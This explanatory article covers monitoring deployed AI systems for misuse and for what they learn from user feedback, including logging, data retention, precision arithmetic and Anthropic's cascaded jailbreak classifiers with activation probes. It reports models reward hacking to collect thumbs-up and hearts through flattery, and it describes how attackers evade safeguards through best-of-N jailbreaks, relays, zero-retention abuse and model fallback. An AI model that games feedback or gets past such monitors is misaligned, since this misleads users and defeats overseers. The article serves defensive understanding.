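# Monitoring Deployed Machine-Learning Systems for Misuse and for What They Learn from Feedback

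## What misuse monitoring and feedback monitoring are

A machine-learning system is software that gets its behaviour from data instead of from rules written by a programmer. Its makers test it before release, but users then use it in ways the tests didn't cover, and the makers often continue training it on what those users do. Watching a system after release is called post-deployment monitoring. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the term for any measurement of a system in use, from whether its servers stay up to whether it complies with the law. Misuse monitoring and feedback monitoring are two parts of that work.

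Misuse monitoring means looking for people who use a system to cause harm or who break the rules of its provider, the organisation that runs the model and gives others access to it. For example, a fraud ring might use forty chatbot accounts, with one asking for affectionate messages to a widower, another for a plausible invoice, and a third for translations of both. Few of the ring's exchanges (an exchange is one user message and the model's reply) would look criminal alone, so the provider searches its records for signs that the accounts are connected and that their requests are parts of one scam. It then decides what to do about them.

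Feedback monitoring tracks what a model learns from feedback. If a company retrains its chatbot on users' thumbs-up ratings, the ratings become a reward signal, the score that training pushes a model to increase. Training may then raise that score through behavior the company didn't want. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of a chatbot improved over repeated releases, reports that users tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. A model trained directly on those ratings can learn to flatter.

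*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case at Meta, where researchers trained a model partly to earn heart emojis instead of thumbs. In a live test, the model received 28% more hearts, but too much of this training produced repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Feedback monitoring aims to detect such changes, preferably before most users encounter them.

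Misuse monitoring searches for rare behavior concentrated in a small number of accounts. Feedback monitoring looks for what a model has learned from ratings, which is spread thinly across all users' conversations. A single cheerful farewell reveals little, so the pattern shows up only when someone compares many replies from one version of the model with many from another. The provider responds to misuse by blocking the user and to unwanted learned behavior by changing the training.

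(The same records can serve other ends. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts it as part of user monitoring to identify vulnerable people whom a system may be harming psychologically. Those people are not misusing anything.)

### Why the two are named together

Misuse monitoring and feedback monitoring appear together in the paper checklist of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The organisers reject papers without the checklist before review. In item 10 of this year's template, on broader impacts, NeurIPS (2026) tells authors whose work could do social harm that they "could also discuss possible mitigation strategies" and gives five examples: gated release (restricting who gets a model), publishing defences as well as attacks, "mechanisms for monitoring misuse", "mechanisms to monitor how a system learns from feedback ...", and making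 machine learning more efficient and accessible.

Because the checklist says "could", an author can complete the item without mentioning any of the five examples. The checklist defines neither kind of monitoring. The conference's own code of ethics, which NeurIPS (2026) prints in its handbook for authors and reviewers, has a separate list of mitigation measures that does not include monitoring. That list runs from documentation and licences to secure storage and responsible release. ACL Rolling Review, a peer-review service for research on language processing, also gives its authors the same five examples, with "NLP" in place of "ML".

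In 2021 the NeurIPS programme chairs replaced the broader impact statement, which had been required in every paper the year before, with the checklist. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the 2020 statements from all 1,898 accepted papers and found a mean length of 169 words, with about 10% of papers in effect opting out. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, explained that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how they discussed it. A separate section is still optional in 2026, but authors should consider possible harms.

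Misuse monitoring and feedback monitoring belong together partly because both use the records of real users, which raises the question of how much of those records anyone should keep and read. They also interfere with each other. Han and colleagues built a second model to predict which replies users would react to with a heart. It sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, because people rarely reward a chatbot for turning them down. Training on that score alone could make a model more willing to help the people a misuse monitor is trying to catch. The researchers tried filtering the problematic examples out of the data, but this helped only marginally, and they relied on a separate safety score to counter the problem. People can also abuse ratings by submitting them in bulk to teach the model something its operator does not want, which is a form of data poisoning.

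Misuse monitoring and feedback monitoring may well fall to different teams. Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories, placing misuse under security and human-AI feedback loops under human factors. They list insufficient research on these loops as a gap, and they include in them not only ratings but also how teams bring customer comments into later training. Security took up a larger share of the literature they reviewed than of the discussion at their workshops with practitioners, while human factors took up a smaller share. This is weak evidence about any one technique, but it suggests that there is less published work on feedback monitoring than practitioners would like.

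### Models that stay fixed and models that keep changing

How to monitor feedback depends on when the model learns from it. Most of what a model has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In some systems, the weights stay fixed between releases. The company collects users' ratings, trains the model on them, and replaces the old version with the new one. In a continually updated system, feedback changes the weights automatically while the service runs. Interconnects' *RLHF, 'online' ML systems, and RL going mainstream*, a newsletter article, makes a similar distinction, saying that updating models from user feedback was an old practice but doing it in real time was new.

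The Meta work followed the fixed pattern, so a monitor could compare the new version with the old one before launch, while it could still be rejected. Han and colleagues gave the same 10,000 prompts to several candidate models and scored the replies with their heart-predicting model. Over ten versions, the average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts from real users. They recommend using the score to help decide whether to release a version, but only alongside checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety, because by itself it mainly captures a positive tone. The high correlation means that the company can predict whether users will press the heart, but it doesn't measure the quality of the replies.

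A continually updated model has no set point for testing unless the operator creates one. The operator has to save copies of the model at intervals, test each copy with the same prompts, and keep an old copy to restore if the latest one goes wrong. Continual updating also makes misuse monitoring harder, because a safeguard that passed its tests may fail on the model a few days later.

"Continually updated" also has a looser commercial sense, in which a company often releases new versions. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) notes that providers of large commercial models do this frequently, and often replace the earlier version without notice. From outside, this can look identical to updating a model on user feedback, because in both cases the same product gives different answers in March and in May. Someone judging a provider's feedback monitoring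 should therefore ask first whether user feedback changes the weights and, if it does, whether anybody examines the result before users get it.

Even when a model's weights are fixed, its users and their requests change. A monitor tuned to last year's scams can therefore become less effective.

### Who can see what

When people use a provider's own chatbot, the provider can see the exchanges and the accounts behind them. But much use comes through businesses that rent access to the model, build products on it and pass along their customers' messages. The provider then sees a stream of requests from each business and may not know whether they come from one person or a hundred thousand.

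OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for such businesses, describes a partial fix. The business can attach a "safety identifier" to each request, which is a stable code for each end user. It makes the code by scrambling an email address or internal user number so that OpenAI does not receive the original. OpenAI can then tell that two requests came from the same user without learning the user's name. OpenAI recommends the identifiers but does not require them, and a person who uses two products may have two unrelated codes.

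Businesses have a reason to send user identifiers. For some models with advanced cybersecurity abilities, OpenAI warns that a whole organisation may lose access over suspicious activity if it doesn't send them. If it does, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Separate rules apply to organisations with zero data retention, a contract under which the provider does not keep their exchanges.

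The business deploying the model, by contrast, may know who its customers are, what they paid for and what they did with the output, but it sees nothing of the provider's other clients. A fraud ring spread over five companies' products would look small to each company. Rao and colleagues cite earlier work for the point that a developer does not know how people use its model unless the business deploying it monitors that use and reports back. The law can prevent such reporting, because activity logs may contain personal data that nobody can share without consent. The privacy promises that companies make to their own corporate clients can also prevent it.

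Users see little beyond their own conversations. They might notice a delay while a check runs, or lose access, but would not normally see the score that caused it. They also can't tell from the interface how a thumbs-up will affect the next version of the model.

Outsiders, including researchers, journalists and most regulators, see the least. In April 2025, Reuel and colleagues knew of no provider that had made its records of user interactions, or even privacy-preserving data about them, widely available. Outsiders instead had conversations that users had volunteered, which are useful for studying ordinary behaviour but presumably poor for studying crime, since fraudsters have little reason to share theirs. To learn how much misuse a provider catches, outsiders must rely mostly on what the provider reports.

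### Recall, false positives and precision

A flag is a monitor's mark that something needs blocking or review. Three rates describe how well a monitor flags, and people mix them up constantly:

- **Recall** is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags.
- **The false-positive rate** is the share of harmless cases that it flags.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged cases that are harmful.

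The first two describe the monitor's behaviour on each kind of case. Precision depends on those two and also on the base rate, meaning how common harmful cases are to begin with. Writing $r$ for recall, $f$ for the false-positive rate and $p$ for the base rate:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

When $p$ is tiny, the second term in the denominator dominates. For example, a hypothetical but plausible provider handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%.

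| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 5,000 | about 9,994,900 | 9,999,900 |

Precision is 90 out of about 5,090, or roughly 1.8%. Some 55 flags are false for each one that is true.

Improving recall would barely raise precision. A monitor that caught all 100 harmful exchanges at the same false-positive rate would have a precision of about 2%. Lowering the false-positive rate would help much more, but it would have to fall about 55-fold, to roughly 0.0009%, before half the flags were right.

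Test results can hide all this. On a test set in which half the examples are harmful, the same monitor's precision is above 99.9%, only because the base rate is higher. Readers therefore need to know what mixture of cases produced a precision figure. They also need to know whether a false-positive rate is measured per exchange or per account. The two can differ greatly, because a person who sends thousands of messages a year has thousands of chances to be wrongly flagged.

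A provider that automatically closed an account at every flag would do so over about 5,000 harmless exchanges a day in order to stop 90 harmful ones. The usual answer is human review, which OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes combining with automated detection. At five minutes a flag, reviewing 5,090 flags takes about 424 hours, or 53 people working eight-hour days. Nearly all the flags would be false alarms, so a reviewer who cleared every case without reading it would be right 98% of the time. A manager can therefore learn almost nothing from a reviewer's overall accuracy. Recall is also hard to estimate in real traffic, because the ten harmful exchanges that the monitor missed never reach a reviewer.

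A second automatic check before human review makes flags much more accurate, because 1.8% of flagged exchanges are harmful, compared with 0.001% of all traffic. If the second check kept 90% of the harmful exchanges and 1% of the harmless ones, 81 true flags and 50 false ones would remain, few enough for a small team to read. This assumes that the second check is no more likely to err on exchanges the first misclassified, which is optimistic. If one classifier (a model trained to sort inputs, here into harmful and harmless) mistakes a chemistry teacher's question for a poisoner's, the next may well do the same.

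The other way to handle low precision is to make the first response mild. One of the milder responses OpenAI describes is to delay a reply while further checks run, so a harmless user waits a few moments. An organisation whose requests repeatedly reach high risk thresholds gets an error and a warning email, and loses access to the model if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days. Waiting for repeated flags screens out one-off mistakes, but it helps the chemistry teacher less, because the teacher will keep asking similar questions. OpenAI blocks an individual user outright only when it has high confidence in a violation. It needs that confidence because, by its own account, it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier.

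## Deciding what to log, how long to keep it and who may read it

To decide whether a flag is right, a reviewer needs a record of what happened. The provider chooses what to record before it knows what it will be looking for, and it can't recover anything it didn't save.

### What a usable log holds

Suppose a member of a fraud ring asks a chatbot for an invoice. An invented record of that exchange might look like this:

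```
time            2026-11-03 14:07:22 UTC
account         A-58213, opened two days earlier
end user        code 9f3c71
payment         prepaid card, fingerprint P-771
network         address at a hosting company, Netherlands
model           version 4.1, safeguards release 212
system prompt   fingerprint 6be0d2, text stored
message         request for a roof-repair invoice, text stored
reply           one-page invoice, text stored
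tool calls      none
fraud score     0.41 (flag at 0.80)
action          allowed
```

The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a business gives the model before any user's message. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same code, but recovering the data from the code is hard.

Nothing in this record would raise a flag. The score is about half the threshold, and it is normal for roofers to send invoices. The record becomes suspicious if 39 other new accounts share the same card and system prompt, but a log of messages alone would not show that.

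| Field | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Time | Spotting bursts of requests and reconstructing the order of events |
| Account and end-user code | Counting flags per person; suspending one user instead of a whole business |
| Payment and network details | Connecting accounts; noticing a stolen key in use from a new place |
| Model version | Tracing a failure to an update; noticing users who move to a less protected model |
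| System prompt | Recognising the same script under several accounts |
| Messages and replies | Judging what a person asked for and got; checking old traffic with a better classifier |
| Tool calls and results | Seeing what an agent did and what it read first |
| Classifier scores | Finding near misses and adjusting thresholds |
| Action taken | Handling appeals; noticing users who rephrase after each refusal |

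Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published cases in which the message text was not enough to reveal misuse. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a studio that used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, where they talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The system prompt looked like that of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception.

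The account field can mislead as well. A hacktivist spent a month using stolen API keys, the passwords that let software use a model, and mixed the requests with those of the keys' owners. All of these requests are recorded under the owners' accounts, so an investigator needs another field, such as the network address, to tell the hacktivist's from the owners'. In another case, the model version helped Anthropic see that staff of Zhipu, a Chinese developer, had given up on extracting hacking skills from Anthropic's best-protected public model and switched to an older one that they thought had weaker safeguards.

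Agents need fuller logs because a harmful instruction may come from a web page or email that the agent reads rather than from its user. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, propose recording which documents the system retrieved, where they came from and a fingerprint of each passage, which changes if someone later plants an instruction in it. They would also log whether a tool returned unexpected fields, and count invisible characters, which attackers insert to break up words that a filter looks for. These proposals come from a position paper and are untested. Operators who store only fingerprints to protect privacy can find only exact copies of a passage, because changing one comma produces a completely different fingerprint.

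### How long two large providers keep it

According to *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Anthropic deletes messages and replies within 30 days when business customers use its API (the interface for other companies' software). If its classifiers flag a chat as breaking the rules, it keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven. It keeps data that comes with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for five years, so customers may extend the storage of a reply by rating it.

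Anthropic's *API and data retention* seems to contradict this, since it says conversation content "is not retained by default" except for the company's strongest models. This appears to refer to what individual API features need to store. The same page sends customers without a special arrangement to the commercial policy, so they should assume their content is kept for 30 days.

OpenAI similarly keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, unless the law requires longer, according to its documentation as quoted in Physea Labs' *How long do vendors keep your data* (2026).

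| Traffic | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API use | Deletes text within 30 days | Keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days |
| Flagged | Keeps text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 | The quoted 30-day rule makes no exception for flagged text |
| Zero data retention | Stores no text after replying, unless flagged | Stores no text after replying; keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse |
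| Strongest models | Requires 30 days' storage, or storage by the customer | Still offers zero data retention |

Under zero-retention contracts, Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers and may keep flagged text for the usual two years. The contracts also do not cover some features. Anthropic stores batches of requests for 29 days and data from its code-execution tool for up to 30 days, and in most cases nothing stops a zero-retention customer from using these features by mistake.

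OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that images are an exception because US law requires the company to report apparent child sexual abuse material. Zero-retention contracts are for businesses, and The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that they never covered consumer ChatGPT plans.

### Whether monitoring can work without stored text

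In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering ordinary zero data retention on its strongest models. It explained in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets through.

That example is a weaker argument for storing text than it looks. If the classifier catches most of the variations, a count of flags per account would expose the attacker, and Anthropic already kept classifier results for zero-retention customers. Stored text matters more when every request scores low and only the combination is harmful, as with the invoice. It also lets a provider search past traffic for a newly discovered scam. The retention period limits how far back that search can go, and 30 days would barely cover the hacktivist's month of activity.

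By September Anthropic was saying that its adversaries deliberately used zero data retention (ZDR). It wrote that state-linked researchers "routinely evade our access controls via relays, ZDR abuse, multi-model fallback" and attempts to fool its classifiers. A relay passes on requests from countries where Anthropic offers no service, and fallback means sending refused requests to another company's model. Anthropic concluded that safe access to advanced biology capabilities requires checks on who the user is and at least some retained data.

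There is specific evidence that zero-retention services are abused. One platform for virologists, for example, used such a service to hide its content. It is unclear how much misuse takes this route, though, and Anthropic found the platform after a classifier blocked a single request, which can be done without stored history. Stored data was more useful for working out who was behind the platform. Its developers had also used accounts outside the zero-retention channel, and Anthropic would probably have learned less if they hadn't.

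OpenAI agrees that some risks appear only across multiple interactions but has chosen a different remedy. Its Private Safety Processing, previewed in August, runs automated checks over related exchanges. The text stays on the customer's infrastructure, or is stored on OpenAI's under encryption keys that only the customer holds. When the system finds a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity but not the text. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share more in an appeal.

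Anthropic announced a similar arrangement in September. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes logs stored in the customer's cloud account, where Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of traffic and sends flags to the customer's staff. The Stack notes that customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. Until the scheme was ready, Anthropic gave eligible customers zero data retention on two of the models for which it had said storage was necessary.

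Both schemes suit a bank worried about a stolen key or a rogue employee. They work less well when the customer itself is dishonest, because a flag sent to that customer warns it that the monitor has noticed the misuse. OpenAI at least receives its own signal and can act on it, but it has no text to examine, so it will struggle to tell a false alarm from a real one. Much therefore depends on how carefully each company decides which customers are eligible.

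*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that hiding text from employees does not hide it from the company's software. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali suggests hardware that keeps data unreadable even to the machine's operator, with remote attestation, which lets an outsider verify which program is running. Appeals, incidents and software updates are still difficult to handle under such designs. When OpenAI previewed its system, it claimed that the system finds patterns without staff reading the text. The Next Web observed that nobody outside the company could check this yet because the technical paper had not been released.

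### What European law requires

The providers' policies set maximum retention periods, while the EU's AI Act sets a minimum only for "high-risk" systems. This legal category includes AI used in hiring, education, credit assessment and medical devices. A general chatbot is not high-risk merely because it is powerful.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list, the log must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the match.

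*Article 19*, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* notes that Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. A company that builds hiring software on a rented model will therefore need to keep its own logs if the model's provider deletes records after 30 days.

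None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply to stand-alone systems in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products such as machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons for the delay.

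A company could meet the six-month minimum and still have a poor log. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that typical records of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors miss failures in how people and AI work together. For example, such records can show that a recruiter accepted a ranking, but not whether the recruiter examined it or could have overruled it.

### The privacy case for deleting early

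People tell chatbots about their illnesses, their marriages and their employers' plans, so a log that is useful to an investigator would also be useful to a thief. A log can also expose people who never knowingly dealt with the provider. Anthropic found that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, had secretly forwarded customers' requests to Claude. One request came from an engineer whose messages contained working passwords for several major Chinese companies. The engineer had no way of knowing that Anthropic would receive or examine them.

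Courts can also override a promise to delete. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a US magistrate judge, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have erased, because the *New York Times* and other publishers suing it for copyright infringement wanted them as possible evidence. The order covered chats that users had deleted themselves, which OpenAI normally removed within 30 days. It did not affect business customers with zero data retention, whose outputs OpenAI did not store. The duty to preserve new logs ended that September, but OpenAI had to keep the data it had already set aside.

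Providers reply that they can limit who reads the logs. For its strongest models, Anthropic lets only a small group of approved reviewers see stored conversations, for instance after an automated flag, and records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. This protects against a curious employee. It does nothing about a court order, against which the short default period is the better protection, because a court can't obtain text that the provider deleted last month. (Summaries of traffic, if they identify nobody, can outlast the text at less risk.)

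Keeping only flagged material for longer is a sensible compromise, but it still means storing many innocent users' exchanges for the longer period. Take the earlier hypothetical provider, with 10 million exchanges a day and about 5,090 flags, of which 90 are correct. Keeping everything for two years would mean storing 7.3 billion exchanges. Keeping everything for 30 days and flagged exchanges for two years would mean storing about 304 million. But about 3.7 million of those would be in the long-term store, and 98% of that store would be harmless, including many exchanges from the chemistry teacher. A provider could remove much of this harmless material by returning an exchange to the 30-day schedule whenever a reviewer or a second classifier clears it.

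### Models that send no logs

All of this assumes that requests pass through a provider's computers. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and the developer receives no logs from it. A company that hosts the model for others could keep logs, but a criminal running it privately has no reason to.

Anthropic ran into this limit in Mali, where a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering roughly 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, which ended Claude's help with the engineering, but the finished platform kept running because it used local models.

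A developer that plans to release a model's weights has to guard against misuse before the release, for example by removing dangerous material from the training data or training the model to refuse harmful requests. Afterward, the developer has no logs showing how often those measures fail.

The European Union's amended AI Act bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, including systems that lack reasonable safeguards against producing such material. If users get around the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures. But lawmakers specify that what counts as reasonable depends on how the provider released the system, such as by open-source release. A provider with a hosted service can block the user and repair the safeguard for everyone. The developer of a downloadable model can publish a safer version, but people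 who already have the old one can keep using it.

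## Screening messages and replies as they are produced

Providers can review logs after a conversation, but some answers do harm as soon as the user reads them, so providers also run classifiers during the conversation. In August 2022 OpenAI gave its API customers a free classifier that scored text for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. In December 2023 Meta released Llama Guard, a language model that checked both prompts and replies against a written list of forbidden categories. Developers could download the model and change the list. Both were general moderation tools. The classifiers that now guard the strongest models have the narrower and harder task of stopping people who may spend days trying to extract dangerous information, such as instructions for a chemical weapon.

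### Training a classifier from written rules

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Real requests for help with such weapons are too rare to provide much training data, so Anthropic's developers write a "constitution", a plain-language list of what users may and may not get help with. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, for example, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the group that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most tightly. A language model then writes examples of allowed and forbidden prompts and replies, and the developers train the classifier on this synthetic data. When the rules change, they can generate new examples and train again.

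A classifier trained this way inherits the gaps in its rules and examples. It lets through some dual-use biology because the rules deliberately permit it. The synthetic examples may also differ from what people type. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes the current version, suggests that data closer to real traffic could produce better classifiers.

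The first version, from 2025, cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompting strategies that get around a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%. It added 23.7% to computing costs and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless queries. Anthropic challenged outsiders to break it, and they found one universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in a harmful domain. Universal jailbreaks are the most worrying because someone building a weapon needs answers to many questions and would otherwise need a new jailbreak for each.

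### Judging the reply in the light of the prompt

The first version checked the prompt with one classifier and the reply with another that had no access to the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues found that the second classifier could miss replies whose harmful meaning was clear only from the prompt. They also measured two attacks that disguised requests and replies without relying on this gap, and both made the model perform worse. On a set of very hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%, but it scored 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. The researchers were not reassured, because the difference between the two attacks suggested that someone could find a third that weakened the model less.

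They replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier. It first scores the prompt. Then, as the model writes its reply, it scores each new batch of tokens (the word fragments a language model produces one at a time) together with everything before it. If the score crosses a threshold, the service stops the reply. The classifier stores its earlier calculations, so it doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for every batch.

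The researchers used the classifier that had been checking prompts, a version of Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 3.5, to check whole exchanges, without training it specially for the task. The new arrangement cost 50% more to run because the old reply classifier had been a smaller model.

### What a cascade costs

A cascade reduces the cost by running a cheap classifier on all traffic and a better, more expensive one only on exchanges that look suspicious. In Anthropic's first cascade, the cheap classifier cost about a third as much as the expensive one and passed on about 10% of traffic. If running the expensive classifier on everything costs 1, the cascade costs

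$$C = \tfrac{1}{3} + 0.10 \times 1 \approx 0.43$$

The first stage accounts for about 77% of that total, because it has to process everything.

Cunningham and colleagues report that the redesigned system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. Most of the reduction came from a newer second-stage classifier, which alone cut compute by a factor of three. That leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade and other changes, less than the 2.3 that the simple calculation predicts, and the researchers do not explain the difference.

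The first stage can tolerate many false positives, since a flag there only triggers a second check. Missing a harmful exchange is more serious, because the second stage never checks it. If the first stage catches 95% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 90% of those, the two stages together catch 85.5%. Anthropic therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of examples from its internal testing.

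OpenAI has also used a two-stage design, but its first classifier checks whether an exchange is about biology, while Anthropic's looks for signs of an attack. A topic filter like OpenAI's presumably escalates more exchanges with students and fewer unexpected cases, though no direct comparison of the two is available.

Reducing the second stage's compute would have helped little at this point, since the total would fall only from 0.43 to 0.33 even if that stage used none. Anthropic therefore needed a first stage that used much less compute.

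### Reading the model's activations

When a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. The model uses them to choose the next token and then normally discards them. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input. Because the model has already processed the text, the probe adds very little computation.

Anthropic's probe is linear, which means that it computes a weighted sum. Let $\psi_t$ be the activations from all layers at token $t$, joined into one long list. The probe calculates

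$$z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b, \qquad p_t = \sigma(z_t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}}$$

Training sets the weights $W$ and the constant $b$. The raw score $z_t$, called a logit, can be any number, and $\sigma$ converts it to a probability that the exchange is harmful. A logit of −4 gives about 2%, 0 gives 50% and 3 gives about 95%.

Scoring every token separately would cause many false alarms, because one alarming word in a history essay could stop the reply. During training, the researchers therefore average the logits over a sliding window of the last $M$ tokens, with $M = 16$:

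$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

If one token scores 8 and the other fifteen score −4, the average is −3.25, which corresponds to a probability of about 4%. The first token alone would have given more than 99.9%. In live use, the probe replaces the window with an exponential moving average, in which older tokens gradually count for less. This requires storing only one number instead of the last 16 scores.

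The second change concerns the training labels. Each training exchange has one label for the whole of it, while the probe has to give a score at every token, before it has the rest of the text. Two exchanges might begin with the same innocent paragraph, after which only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe toward 50% on the shared paragraph, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving more weight to the tokens with the highest scores:

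$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\,\ell\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. The loss $\ell$, binary cross-entropy, is small when the probe gives the correct label a high probability. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate, and the researchers set it to 1.

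As a small example, take three positions with averaged logits of −4, −4 and 3. The third gets 99.8% of the weight.

| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.7 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.0 | 3.0 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe did well to give low scores at first and a high one when the harm appeared, but equal weighting would still penalise it heavily for the two low scores. If the exchange is harmless, the high score is a false alarm that would have stopped the reply, and the weighted loss penalises it three times as much as equal weighting would. In the researchers' tests, averaging and weighting each reduced successful attacks, and using both worked best.

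For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

The probe is also surprisingly accurate. In 2025 Anthropic reported that linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the guarded model. Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe trained with the new method on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which people had tried to extract CBRN information. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, nearly as low a rate as with a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than that classifier did.

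Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than either alone, because their mistakes overlapped less than those of two text classifiers. The researchers chose the best mixture on the same data they used to test it, which biases the result upward. The bias is probably small, since an equal mixture did almost as well.

Anthropic also says that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its activations. The recorded exchanges can't show whether this is true, because the people who wrote them were not trying to fool the probe.

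Probes also require access to the model's activations, so a business that uses a model through an API will usually have to screen the text instead. The model's provider can use probes but has to train a new one for each new model.

### The final system and its test results

In Constitutional Classifiers++, the probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku 4.5 classifier. The system then combines the two logits:

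$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

With an almost free first stage, the cost relative to running the second classifier on everything falls to about 0.055. That is roughly an eighth of the first cascade's 0.43, and an eightfold reduction is what Cunningham and colleagues report. Compared with the single exchange classifier, the final system is about 40 times cheaper. (The exchange classifier was unusually expensive, though. Compared with the older pair of classifiers, the reduction is about 29-fold.)

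The researchers tested each version by red-teaming, in which people try to defeat a safeguard to find its weaknesses. They gave outside testers eight CBRN questions and offered up to $35,000 for a strategy that worked on all of them. They classed an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five questions, each with at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give. Language models graded the answers.

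| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Relative cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| First cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The rates fall steadily, but the counts behind them are small. The exchange classifier received 24.5% of the queries in the first two rows. If it were no harder to break than the older pair, it should have had about 3.7 of the 15 vulnerabilities in those rows, but it had two. An exact test gives a probability of about 0.25 for two or fewer by chance, which is weak evidence of an improvement. The same test gives about 0.15 for the final system against the older pair.

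Pooling the three newer systems gives stronger evidence of improvement. Together they had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, which would happen by chance about 4.5% of the time if they were no better than the older pair. But this calculation treats the vulnerabilities as independent, and one skilled tester may have found several. For the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight test questions, altered the rewards and gave testers sample questions with the grading criteria. Better classifiers therefore may not explain the whole decline.

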